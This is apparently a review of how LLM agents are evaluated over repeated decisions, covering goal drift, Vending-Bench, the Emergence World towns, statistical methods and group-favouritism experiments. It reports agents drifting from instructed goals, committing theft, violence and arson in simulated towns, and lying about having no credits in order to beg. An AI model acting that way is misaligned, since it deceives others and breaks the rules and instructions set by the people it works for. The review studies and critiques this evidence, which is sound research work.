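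The drift came back when the models took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each of the other models continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a version where the temporary goal lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably reached zero drift within ten steps of taking over.

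This is the best evidence in these studies that a record of past behaviour can mislead a model that would otherwise behave correctly. But the new model took over both a misleading history and a portfolio full of the wrong shares. Many models in the 32-step version invested new money correctly and left the old shares alone. They might have done the same in a new conversation that showed them only the portfolio. The takeover from GPT-4o mini under pressure also used a single 30-step history, and another history might have had a stronger or weaker effect.

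A different experiment removes part of this uncertainty. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instructions to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. Failing to sell old shares could not alone produce this result, because most of the models followed either the old goal almost perfectly or the new one.

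The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the instructions told the model to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the most severe cases first. After taking over a drifted run under pressure, every newer model except Qwen3-235B recovered well. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. A queue also changes as patients come and go, so the model taking over has fewer old mistakes to undo. Because the results differed between these tasks, it is hard to know how far either would carry over to ordinary office work.

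### A business that runs for millions of tokens

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) gives a model a simulated vending machine business to run. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each of these jobs is easy on its own, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. In some of these runs, the model then went into a long, irrelevant "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered.

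The failures did not clearly coincide with the context filling up, so running out of space is unlikely to be the main cause. As in the *BioBlue* runs, one mistake made a lasting breakdown more likely. A tester can't tell from a profit figure whether the mistakes lean in one direction. To find a bias, they would have to check, for example, whether a model orders too much in run after run. These results also come from models of early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

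### Five worlds with ten agents each

Models have far more freedom in an open-ended world than when running a vending machine. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) puts ten agents in a simulated town with more than 40 locations, over 120 tools, live news and weather, and a town hall where agents can propose and vote on rules. Agents can die from lack of energy or by a vote. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the software provides tools for all three. Four of the five towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's website, *Emergence World*.

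| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | How long the town lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | Full run |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Full run |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Full run |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | About 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Under 7 days |

The crime totals can be misleading. Grok's town had far fewer crimes than Gemini's, but both averaged about 46 a day while they lasted. GPT-5-mini's town had few crimes because its agents did too little to stay alive. Claude's town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. The researchers checked suspicious statements against each agent's credit record and found 18 cases in Claude's town of agents begging for credits by claiming to have none when they still had some. They found seven such cases in the mixed town, four in Grok's and three in Gemini's.

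News reports presented the outcomes as differences between the models. For instance, Donmez (2026), in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*, reported "stark differences in behavior among leading AI models". One town per model isn't enough to establish that the models differ. The ten agents in a town affect one another, so a fire or a failed vote changes what all of them do next. Each town therefore gives one result, much as a population that settles on a letter in the naming game gives one outcome however many agents it has.

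Suppose every town had a 50% chance of dying out, whichever model ran it. If four models each ran one town, some towns would survive and others would die out in 14 of the 16 equally likely combinations. In those cases, an observer could report that some models build lasting societies and others destroy theirs.

Repeating each town would test this explanation. If it were true and each model had three towns, there would be only a 1 in 256 chance that every model's three towns would end the same way as each other. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report that the general behaviour was consistent, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation for the largest differences. But they give detailed results for only one "representative" run of each town, and they don't say how many other runs there were or what counted as consistent. They make no statistical claims about how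 the models rank.

### Whether the agents in the towns changed

Emergence AI's boldest claim is that behaviour drifted as agents influenced one another. The company states that Claude agents, peaceful on their own, took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The paper reports three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one of the two Claude agents. These may reflect the influence of its neighbours, but they could just as well come from one unusual quarrel.

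Grok's agents changed more, committing violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to a law-abiding majority restraining them, but they also praise the Claude agents for keeping up their research among a "high-violation majority". In fact, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, and the third committed three. Agents running the same model in the same town can therefore behave very differently, perhaps because of their roles or early experiences. The paper doesn't explain why it counts 237 violations when the website reports 352 crimes.

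The timing of the crimes also gives little support for drift. In Gemini's town the total rose in a nearly straight line for 15 days, so the crime rate hardly changed. In the mixed town the total rose steeply and then levelled off, and the paper suggests that the agents may have developed some restraint. But according to the website, seven of the ten agents died at about that point, which would reduce crime even if the survivors behaved as before. The finding that the outcomes were already visible within the first week is also weaker than it sounds, because two of the five towns had died out by then.

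Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* describes Emergence World as a product of the company, and all the paper's authors work there. The company's website also argues that future AI systems need formally verified safety architectures. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to the logs than to the company's interpretation of them. The company has released prompts and logs that others can check.

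The platform could provide a much stronger test because it saves the complete state of a town. Researchers could copy a town on day 5, run ten copies to day 15 and see how often they end the same way. They could also replace one agent's model in half of the copies and change nothing else. If crime then rose only in those copies, the new model would be the likely cause.

It is even harder to isolate one model's behaviour in AI Village, a project by the nonprofit Sage. Agents from several developers share one group chat and work on goals such as raising money for charity, so they influence one another, and there is no second run from the same starting point for comparison. The logs can reveal behaviour worth testing, such as an agent repeating a false claim, but a controlled experiment would be needed to find out whether the model does so regularly.

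## Telling a bias from random variation

To find out whether a model does something regularly, a tester has to run it repeatedly and work out how much the results would vary by chance. Researchers often skip the second step. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% reported any statistics. Repeated decisions are also harder to analyze because the choices within a run influence one another.

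### Why the run is the unit of analysis

The usual formula for a margin of error assumes independent observations. Ten runs of 100 steps don't provide 1,000 of these, because each choice becomes part of the history behind the next one. Once a run has settled on planet X, its 60th visit to X adds almost no information beyond the 59th.

The correlation ρ between two choices from the same run measures this overlap. If an experiment has R runs of M steps each, it carries as much information as

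n = RM / [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

independent choices. For 10 runs of 100 steps and a correlation of 0.3, n is 1,000/30.7, or about 33. The 95% margin on a 50% share is then 1.96 × √(0.25/33), which is about 17 percentage points. Treating all 1,000 choices as independent gives a margin of 3 points. Even 17 is a little optimistic, because the tester has to estimate the spread from only ten runs, and the standard correction for that raises the margin to about 20.

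A correlation of 0.3 is not unusual. A Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each colour has a correlation of 1/3, and DeepSeek's spread of 0.45 between runs of the planet game implies a correlation of about 0.8.

| Design, correlation 0.3 | Total choices | Equivalent independent choices | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 runs of 100 steps | 1,000 | 33 | 17 points |
| 10 runs of 1,000 steps | 10,000 | 33 | 17 points |
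| 100 runs of 10 steps | 1,000 | 270 | 6 points |
| 100 runs of 100 steps | 10,000 | 326 | 5 points |

Making the runs ten times longer adds almost no precision, since n can never exceed R/ρ. Many short runs give a more precise estimate, but they can't reveal a bias that takes 50 steps to appear. The tester should therefore make each run long enough for the bias to appear, then do as many runs as the budget allows.

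The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as its share of visits to X, and analyse those numbers. Wang and colleagues did this with their 200 runs per condition. GPT-4.1 leaned towards X by 3 to 5 points on average, with a margin of error of 6, so the experiment doesn't establish a directional bias in that model. If they had treated the 20,000 choices as independent, the margin would have been 0.7 points and the lean would have looked certain. Gemini-2.5's lean of 11 points at the strictest setting exceeded its margin of 6.

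An alternative is to keep every choice in the analysis and correct the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary if someone repeated the experiment. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for benchmarks whose questions come in groups. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Miller's formula multiplies the deviations from the mean for each pair of answers in the same group, then adds up the products. When the groups are runs of equal length, it gives nearly the same result as analysing one number per run.

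When agents interact, the independent unit is the whole population, as it was for the simulated towns.

### What a clean record can rule out

If a model's true failure rate per run is p, the probability that it completes ten runs without a failure is (1 − p)¹⁰. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 26%, so ten runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 26% (with 95% confidence, one-sided).

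A failure rate sounds lower when it is quoted per step than per run. Zero failures in 1,000 steps is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3% per step, which gives a 26% chance of at least one failure in a run of 100 steps. A tester needs 59 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 5% per run, and 299 to rule out 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs of the simulated fund, which rules out an average failure rate above about 1.2% per run. However, those runs covered several conditions, and the rate in one of them could be higher than the average.

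### A reference, and simulated players to go with it

Before collecting any data, the tester should write down which reference will define the bias. Choosing it afterwards makes it too easy to find one that the model departs from.

The tester next needs to know what score an unbiased player would get. This score is often not zero. In the hiring game, for example, random assignment scores 0.25. The tester can write a short program that chooses at random, have it play the same number of runs and steps as the model, and score its choices with the same code, including the rules for invalid answers. Repeating this simulated experiment 10,000 times shows how much the score varies by chance. If 120 of the 10,000 simulated experiments score at least as high as the model did, the p-value is 1.2%.

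A random player is the right comparison for judging lopsidedness, but it is little help in judging whether a model learned well. To judge learning, Wang and colleagues compared the models with an oracle, a player who already knows which planet is better, and concluded that the models underperformed. But no player who has to discover the better planet can match an oracle on average. When the planets are unequal, a player who tries each one five times and then stays with whichever gave more rewards, breaking ties at random, averages about 70 rewards per 100 rounds. Two of the models collected more than that at the strict setting, 73 and 74. By this standard those models did well, though trying the better planet first gave them a head start. A tester should therefore simulate at least one competent learner as well as a random player and an oracle.

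If a language model scores the runs, its mistakes can make a bias appear where there is none or hide a real one. Arawjo found that tests on a model judge's raw scores give too many false positives, and that, by many numeric measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge and human raters agreed almost perfectly. The remedy is to have people score a random subset of the runs and adjust the judge's overall average by the difference between the judge's and people's averages on that subset. For example, if the judge labels 40% of all runs as biased, and on the subset it labels 44% where people label 32%, the corrected figure is 28%. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels for this, and the correction has its own margin of error.

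### Separate tests for direction and lopsidedness

A single test of whether the choices differ from chance would not distinguish directional bias from lock-in. To test for lopsidedness, the tester compares the spread of the run averages, or the number of extreme runs, with the simulated random player's results. A few extreme runs may be enough, because a fair chooser gives one option at least 30 of 40 choices in only about 0.2% of runs. Even two such runs out of 20 would happen by chance in less than one in a thousand experiments.

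Testing whether a bias consistently favors one option takes many more runs, because a run that locks in on an option provides little more than one observation. If option X wins 13 of 20 runs, a fair process would produce a result at least that uneven 26% of the time. If X wins 16 of 20, the figure is 1.2%.

A tester can calculate in advance how many runs the direction test will need. Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models, and the version for comparing one model with a fixed reference is

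R = (1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²,

where s is the standard deviation of the run averages and d is the smallest lean worth detecting. The two constants give a 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a lean of size d. GPT-4.1's run averages had a standard deviation of 0.40 at the moderate setting. Detecting a lean of 5 points would therefore take about 500 runs, or two and a half times as many as Wang and colleagues used.

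### Why temperature 0 does not remove the noise

Setting the temperature to 0 seems like a way to deal with random variation using less compute. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested this on 500 software repair tasks. They combined each of three models with each of two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and ran each combination ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at 0, for 60,000 attempts in total.

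The results still varied at temperature 0. One combination, Qwen3-32B with a scaffold called R2E-Gym, solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run. Rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and the way a server groups requests can change which word ranks highest when two are nearly tied. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies, because each was now working from a different history.

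Bjarnason and colleagues also report that the spread sometimes grew at temperature 0. In their clearest case, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points, but with ten runs at each setting, chance could account for this increase. Chance is a less likely explanation for the change in performance. With the same scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, so the lower setting had changed the behaviour under study.

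Miller shows why reducing visible randomness does not necessarily make a result more precise. In one example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 1, the variance of a single answer's score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from sampling. The tester can average out the 1/6 by asking each question many times. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, so repeating each question does not reduce it.

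In repeated decisions, a low temperature can also hide whole paths. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model picks X over Y 51% of the time on its first step and then stays with whatever it picked. About half the runs end up on each option, so the tester sees lock-in but little preference for either option. At temperature 0, practically every run follows X, and the same model appears extremely biased toward X. The tester also wouldn't see what happens after the model picks Y, which users would encounter almost half the time at temperature 1.

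Ten runs at temperature 0 may be nearly identical unless the task itself supplies different random events, so they should not count as ten independent results. It is better to run the model at the temperature people will use, with a new random seed for each run, and then repeat the experiment at other temperatures to see whether the conclusion holds.

### Separating runs, models and wordings

An experiment with several models and several wordings of the prompt has more than one source of variation. A multilevel model, also known as a hierarchical or mixed model, estimates them together. A basic version for a choice between X and Y is

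ln[p / (1 − p)] = μ + m + w + r,

where p is the probability of choosing X. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is 0 when p is 50%. The term μ is the overall lean, m is the departure of a particular language model from it, w that of a wording and r that of a single run. The analysis assumes that each kind of departure follows a bell curve around zero and estimates the width of each curve.

These estimates separate direction from lopsidedness. A μ far from 0 indicates a directional bias. Wide variation in r with μ near 0 indicates lock-in. For example, if r has a standard deviation of 3, a run one standard deviation above the average chooses X 95% of the time, and a run one standard deviation below chooses it 5% of the time. Wide variation in w means the result depends on the phrasing.

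Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend multilevel models for AI evaluations, particularly when each condition has fewer than 20 data points. Their method and software package, *HiBayES*, from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the estimate for a condition with few data more stable by pulling it towards the average of the others. It also stops the largest condition from dominating the overall estimate. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly and 47% of 1,257 coding questions. Pooling all the answers gives an overall score of 78%, while the multilevel estimate is about two thirds, midway between the scores for the two kinds of task. If one wording received most of the runs, it would distort a pooled estimate of bias in the same way.

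*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second have a wider margin of error because they allow for the choice of questions. Likewise, a tester who has tried four wordings can report the bias under those four or estimate it for wordings in general, and needs to say which.

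A cluster bootstrap makes fewer assumptions than a multilevel model. The analyst draws whole runs at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result thousands of times. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that, in a test on agents, the bootstrap's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times as sensitive to the amount of data as the multilevel model's. The paper promotes the HiBayES package, so an independent comparison would carry more weight. But Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100, based on separate simulations.

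An analyst can't learn much about wording in general from three wordings, whatever the method, and the estimate of their spread will depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions. The basic equation also gives each run a constant lean from its first step, whereas in lock-in the lean develops as results come in. An analyst who wants to study that development has to add the previous choices and rewards to the equation, but one number per run is enough to show where the runs ended up.

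### A design that follows most of these steps

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, October 2026) provides a good example of a statistical design for interacting agents. Eight agents, split into two teams with arbitrary names, share out points for ten rounds. Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions under matched conditions, for example with and without the history of those rounds. Chen measures favouritism as the points given to a team-mate minus the points given to a member of the other team, so it ranges from −10 to 10.

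Agents in a society share a history, so Chen reduces every comparison to one value per society. When both conditions come from the same societies, a paired test subtracts one condition's value from the other's within each society, which removes differences between societies that affect both conditions equally. If the two sets of values have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. When the conditions come from different societies, Chen uses a test that doesn't assume equal variances.

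The study includes 1,115 tests on individual models. If none of the effects were real, about 56 tests would have p-values below 0.05. Chen therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep the expected share of false positives among the reported findings below a chosen level, here 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th of N with 0.05k/N, and accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its limit. For example, if five tests have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.035 and 0.20, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four count as findings. Under the stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/N, only the first would count.

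Chen also avoids treating a large p-value as proof of no effect, since the experiment may only have been too small. To claim that an effect is absent, Chen uses an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the effect is smaller than a stated limit, in this case one point in either direction. The test consists of two one-sided tests, one against −1 and the other against +1, and the effect has to pass both. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% interval lies between the limits.

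Suppose the average effect over eight societies is 0.2 points. If the standard error is 0.3, the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.8 and the tester can claim equivalence. If the standard error is 0.6, the interval runs from −0.9 to 1.3 and the result is inconclusive. An ordinary test would find no significant effect in either case. The tester should base the equivalence limit on the smallest bias that would matter in practice, and set it before seeing the results.

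Luettgau and colleagues propose a different rule, under which two models perform equally if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. That rule can mislead when data are scarce. If two models each succeed in 5 of 10 attempts, both intervals run from about 23% to 77%, so the models count as equal, yet their true success rates could easily differ by 20 points. Calculating an interval for the difference itself and checking whether it stays within a stated limit avoids this problem.

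Chen planned five robustness checks in advance: new random seeds, lower temperatures, reworded prompts, different numbers of rounds, and no history. A separate program replays each society from its log to confirm that the software sent every prompt exactly once.

The design's main weakness is that it has only four to eight societies per condition. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 data points. Small samples can establish large, consistent effects, but they leave wide margins of error on small ones. To generalise across models, Chen treats 15 OpenAI models as 15 independent units. Models from one developer probably share training data and methods, so they likely provide less information than 15 unrelated models would, just as 100 steps provide less than 100 independent choices.

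### Checking that a fitted model can find the truth

Some studies not only count choices but also fit a model of the decision process, such as a learning model with a learning rate α and an inverse temperature β. Fitting software returns values for these parameters whether or not the data can determine them. Parameter recovery tests whether the data can, by fitting the model to choices from simulated players whose parameters the analyst already knows.

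The analyst picks, say, 200 pairs of α and β across the plausible range and simulates a player for each, with the same number of rounds and the same rewards as the real experiment. The analyst then fits the model to the simulated choices and compares the estimates with the true values. If they match closely, the analyst can place some trust in the estimates for language models. Otherwise, the experiment needs more rounds or a different task.

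Recovery often fails because a change in one setting can offset a change in the other. Suppose both options start with a value of 0.5 and the first one gives a reward. A player with α = 0.1 and β = 10 then chooses it again with probability 62%, and so does a player with α = 0.2 and β = 5. After a second reward in a row, the probabilities are 72% and 71%. They differ clearly only after about ten rewards in a row, when they reach 96% and 90%. An experiment with few rounds therefore can't determine whether a player learns slowly and chooses decisively or learns faster and chooses less consistently.

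The fit to the planet game, with its cap of 5 on β, needs such a check, but Wang and colleagues don't report one. If they had simulated players with β values of 5, 15 and 50, the fit would have estimated all three at 5 or less, and the estimates of α might have shifted to compensate. They report that the estimates of α were highly reliable from run to run, which shows that the method is consistent but not that it is accurate.

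The analyst should also simulate players that follow a different rule, such as repeating their last choice out of habit, and fit the same learning model to them. If the fit also gives a low α and a β at the cap, those values aren't evidence that a language model learns from rewards. The analyst could then fit a second model with a term for habit and check which of the two better predicts new runs. This would show whether the data can distinguish the explanations.

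Abels and colleagues' test with personas was close to a recovery test on real language models, but a mismatch could also mean that a model had not followed its persona. Simulated players always follow their settings, so any mismatch must come from the task or the fitting method.

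## Telling a bias from an effect of the prompt

More runs shrink the margin of error, but they can't remove an influence that is the same in every run. If a prompt always lists planet X first and the model leans towards whatever comes first, the result will look exactly like a directional bias towards X. To tell the two apart, a tester has to change the prompt and check whether the model still leans towards X.

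| Influence of the prompt | How it can pass for a bias | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Order and names of the options | The model favours the first option, or a word with pleasant associations | Draw the order and names at random for each run |
| Wording | The effect depends on one phrase or layout | Use several versions with the same meaning |
| Choices that cost nothing | The model shows a preference it would not pay for | Offer the same choice with a cost attached |
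| Hints about the expected result | The model does what the prompt suggests it should | Remove the hint, then reverse it |
| Recognition of a famous experiment | The model repeats a published result | Invent the content, change the payoffs, or script a history in which the published result predicts the wrong choice |

Order and names, which were already a problem in the planet game, are the easiest to control. Chen's study of labelled teams uses most of the other controls to investigate why language models favour their own group.

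### Separating the label from the history

In the 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues found that people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) tested six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters for the same effect. Ten agents were labelled Kappa and ten Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent chose how to treat a randomly selected peer, with options ranging from offering an alliance to gossiping. Each agent had a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other agent, and the prompt listed these scores at each turn.

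With the labels hidden, agents trusted both groups about equally, with an average gap below 0.008 for every model. With the labels visible, they trusted their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100, and the gap was still growing at turn 500. A preference for one of the names can't explain this. If every agent trusted Kappas more, Kappa agents would seem to favour their own group, Tilon agents would seem to favour the other group, and the two effects would cancel out.

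But this design doesn't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the history. The labels affected the early actions, those actions changed the trust scores, and the scores went back into the prompt. The software's rules also widen the gap, because a kind act raises trust on both sides.

Chen uses matched conditions to tell a bias from an effect of the prompt. After the ten rounds of sharing points, each agent has a log of about 30 events, such as a Blue agent giving it 4 of 10 points and giving 6 to someone else. The agent then makes a series of separate decisions, each with no memory of the previous ones. The prompt either includes the log or leaves it out, and the team labels of the two candidates are either visible or hidden. The software reshuffles the team names for every society.

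If F is the favouritism in a condition (points to the team-mate minus points to the other candidate), then

label effect = F(no history, labels shown) − F(no history, labels hidden),

history effect = F(history, labels shown) − F(no history, labels shown).

Chen calls the first of these the cue effect.

### Adding a cost

According to Chen, in every published test of language models with minimal groups, the agent had to divide points between two others and keep none. Chen ran this version, with a prompt stating that the agent receives nothing either way, and a second version in which the agent could keep any of the ten points for itself.

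| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2.72 | 1.53 | −0.24 | 0.73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

gpt-4.1-mini responded almost entirely to the label in the free task and almost entirely to the history in the costly one, so a tester who ran only the free task would miss the effect of the history. In all 12 OpenAI models with a label effect above 3 points in the free task, that effect fell by 2 to 7 points when giving had a cost.

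With the free prompt, the agent gave all ten points to one candidate in over half of its decisions. To find the phrase responsible, Chen changed the prompt one piece at a time. The share fell to 25% after deleting only the sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing, and to zero after adding the option to keep points.

Chen attributes the small history effect in the free task to a ceiling, since history can add almost nothing if the label already leads the model to give nearly every point to the team-mate. This explanation fits gpt-5.6-terra better than gpt-4.1-mini. The label effect of 6.23 for gpt-4.1-mini means that the team-mate gets about 8 of the 10 points, so history could have added nearly 4 more points of favouritism, but it added 0.42.

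The amount that agents gave away also affects the comparison. In the variant that added an option to keep points, agents kept about four points and the label effect was about 2.6. If agents showed no favouritism with the labels hidden, they gave the team-mate about 4.3 of the remaining points and the other candidate 1.7, a split that Chen describes as almost even. That is a 72% share for the team-mate, not far below the 81% implied by gpt-4.1-mini's label effect in the free task.

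History can inflate the score in the same way. Agents in the costly task kept 3.4 to 8.7 of their ten points without a history, but all but two of the models kept 2.8 or less with a history. If an agent splits what it gives away 70:30, it shows 2 points of favouritism when it gives away five points and 4 when it gives away ten. A history that only made agents more generous would therefore still raise the score. Greater generosity can't be the main explanation for the history effect in gpt-5.6-terra, which gave almost everything to its team-mate once it had a history. For the models in between, the team-mate's share of the points would be a useful second measure.

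The loss of points also exists only in the prompt. Keeping points doesn't benefit a model, so the task that deducts them shows how the model plays the role of an agent with something to lose.

### More rounds and new wordings

If the history drives the favouritism, more history should produce more of it. Chen varied the number of rounds from 0 to 20, and the history effect rose steadily in most models. It was close to its maximum after two rounds in gpt-5.6-luna and gpt-5.6-terra, but was still rising between 10 and 20 rounds in gpt-4.1 and o3. In three models, including GPT-6 Astra, it stayed flat. The effect also extended to two newcomers who appeared in the log with team labels but had not yet interacted with anyone. For gpt-4.1-mini, the history effect towards them was 3.49, nearly as large as towards agents it had played with.

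In these later experiments, agents built up their history in the free task, where the label has its strongest effect, so the label helped create the history that the agents then followed. The two effects are what the label and the history each add at the moment of decision, but the label and the history are not independent causes.

Rewording the prompt changed the results more. Chen wrote four versions of the prompt: the original, one in plain prose, a compressed list of keys and values, and one that used "team" instead of "group". In the free task, the label effect moved by 3 to 5 points between versions. In the costly task, the label effect stayed small in all four versions, but the history effect stayed within 2 points on only seven of the 15 OpenAI models. The plain-prose version reduced gpt-4.1-mini's history effect from 3.77 to −0.10.

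The model that best illustrates the effect of a cost shows no history effect when the same task is written in ordinary prose. Chen therefore makes the strong claim only for nine models whose history effect exceeded 2 points under every wording.

Information that seems incidental to the decision can affect favouritism as much as phrasing does. In a version with three groups of unequal wealth, gpt-4.1-mini showed 6.7 points of favouritism when the prompt left out each agent's wealth and 4.0 points when the prompt included it. Displaying wealth lowered favouritism even when every agent had the same amount.

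### Fresh names and hidden group bias

Hiding the group labels after agents have played together is a poor test for a lasting group bias if the agents can still look up who was in which group. Many of Chen's models still favoured their own side with the labels hidden, but their logs recorded which agent was on which team and the candidates kept their names, so the models could still tell who was on their side.

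Chen therefore gave the two candidates new names and left the log unchanged. Favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, and from 6.58 to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5. When the labels were visible, new names made no difference on 11 of the 15 models, so the label alone was enough to connect a candidate with the history.

Chen says earlier work interpreted favouritism without labels as a group bias that standard audits miss, and cites Lee for this. In Lee's main comparison, however, the bias was absent when the labels were hidden. Lee's remark about audits concerns a different problem. When labels were visible, the models directed their kinder actions at their own group but did not choose more hostile actions overall, so an audit that only counted types of action would have missed this bias.

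The fresh names show that favouritism without labels depended on recognising the candidates, but they don't show why a recognised candidate did better. An agent might favour A7 because A7 was generous to it or because the agent remembers that A7 is on its team, and a new name removes both reasons. Telling them apart requires a history in which the more generous candidate is on the other team.

### Scripted histories

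Chen wrote such a history, along with five others, and gave them to the agents in place of the live ten rounds. The scripts were:

- Polarised: each team favours itself.
- Even: everyone splits the points equally.
- Reversed: the agent's own team favours the other team.
- Conflicting: each team favours itself, but the team-mate in the test has been stingy to the agent and the outsider generous.
- Own past: the polarised script, cut down to the agent's own allocations.
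- Others' past: the polarised script, cut down to everyone else's allocations.

The table gives favouritism in the costly task, with labels hidden at the decision.

| Script | gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-5.6-terra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarised | 5.97 | 8.96 | 5.61 | 5.74 | 0.83 |
| Even | 1.15 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Reversed | −5.04 | −9.01 | −6.72 | −5.91 | −3.23 |
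| Conflicting | 4.31 | −8.85 | −7.51 | −4.80 | −4.02 |
| Own past | 5.07 | 6.33 | 0.23 | 1.61 | −0.28 |
| Others' past | 4.21 | 8.43 | 4.96 | 3.63 | 0.65 |

After the even script, no model showed more than 1.6 points of favouritism. After the reversed script, every model favoured the other team. A fixed preference for their own team would have persisted after both scripts, so Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed.

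An agent that repaid generosity would produce much the same numbers as one biased towards its team, because its team-mates have given it more points in a polarised history and fewer in a reversed one. In the conflicting script, the candidates' own conduct runs against the pattern of their teams. Conduct had more influence than the team pattern on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Its influence on gpt-5.6-terra was so strong that the conflicting script had practically the same effect as the reversed one. The four smallest models, including gpt-4.1-mini, favoured their team.

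Repayment can't explain all of the favouritism. The agents also favoured strangers from their own team, who had never given them anything. gpt-4.1-mini still showed 5.07 points of favouritism when it saw only its own past allocations, with no record of anyone's generosity. That looks more like the tendency to repeat earlier choices that other experiments found in small models. "Conformity" therefore probably covers several tendencies whose strength varies by model.

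Chen tested the explanation further by predicting how agents would behave in new situations. If agents follow the group's norm, then after two team-mates have mistreated an agent, a public reprimand from the rest of the team should restore more of the agent's favouritism towards the team than an apology would. This happened with 14 of 15 models. With gpt-5.6-terra, favouritism towards the team was 2.3 points after no response, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the culprits returned the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. Chen also predicted that a team-mate winning a prize and sharing it would change how agents treated the rest of the team, but it did not. Chen suggests that agents infer a norm only from repeated behaviour, which is plausible but was proposed after the result was known.

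The same experiments show how the list of available actions can make a model look loyal. When the other team mistreated its group, GPT-6 Astra never said it would leave, even if it could join a neutral third team. But when Chen let agents give up 3 of their 10 points to switch teams, all the Astra agents switched.

### Even-handed in live play

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, split its points equally in 590 of 592 replies in live play, so no test based on its own games would detect a group bias. But when given a scripted polarised history, it showed 5.6 points of favouritism, about as much as gpt-4.1-mini.

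The separate records explain why. Astra ignored a record of its own past favouritism (0.2 points) but followed a record of other agents' favouritism (5.0). In live play, all the other agents were also Astra and all opened with an even split, so each saw only fair behaviour to follow. A longer test would have gone the same way, since the number of rounds made no difference. A live repeated test can therefore miss a disposition that the model's own play never triggers.

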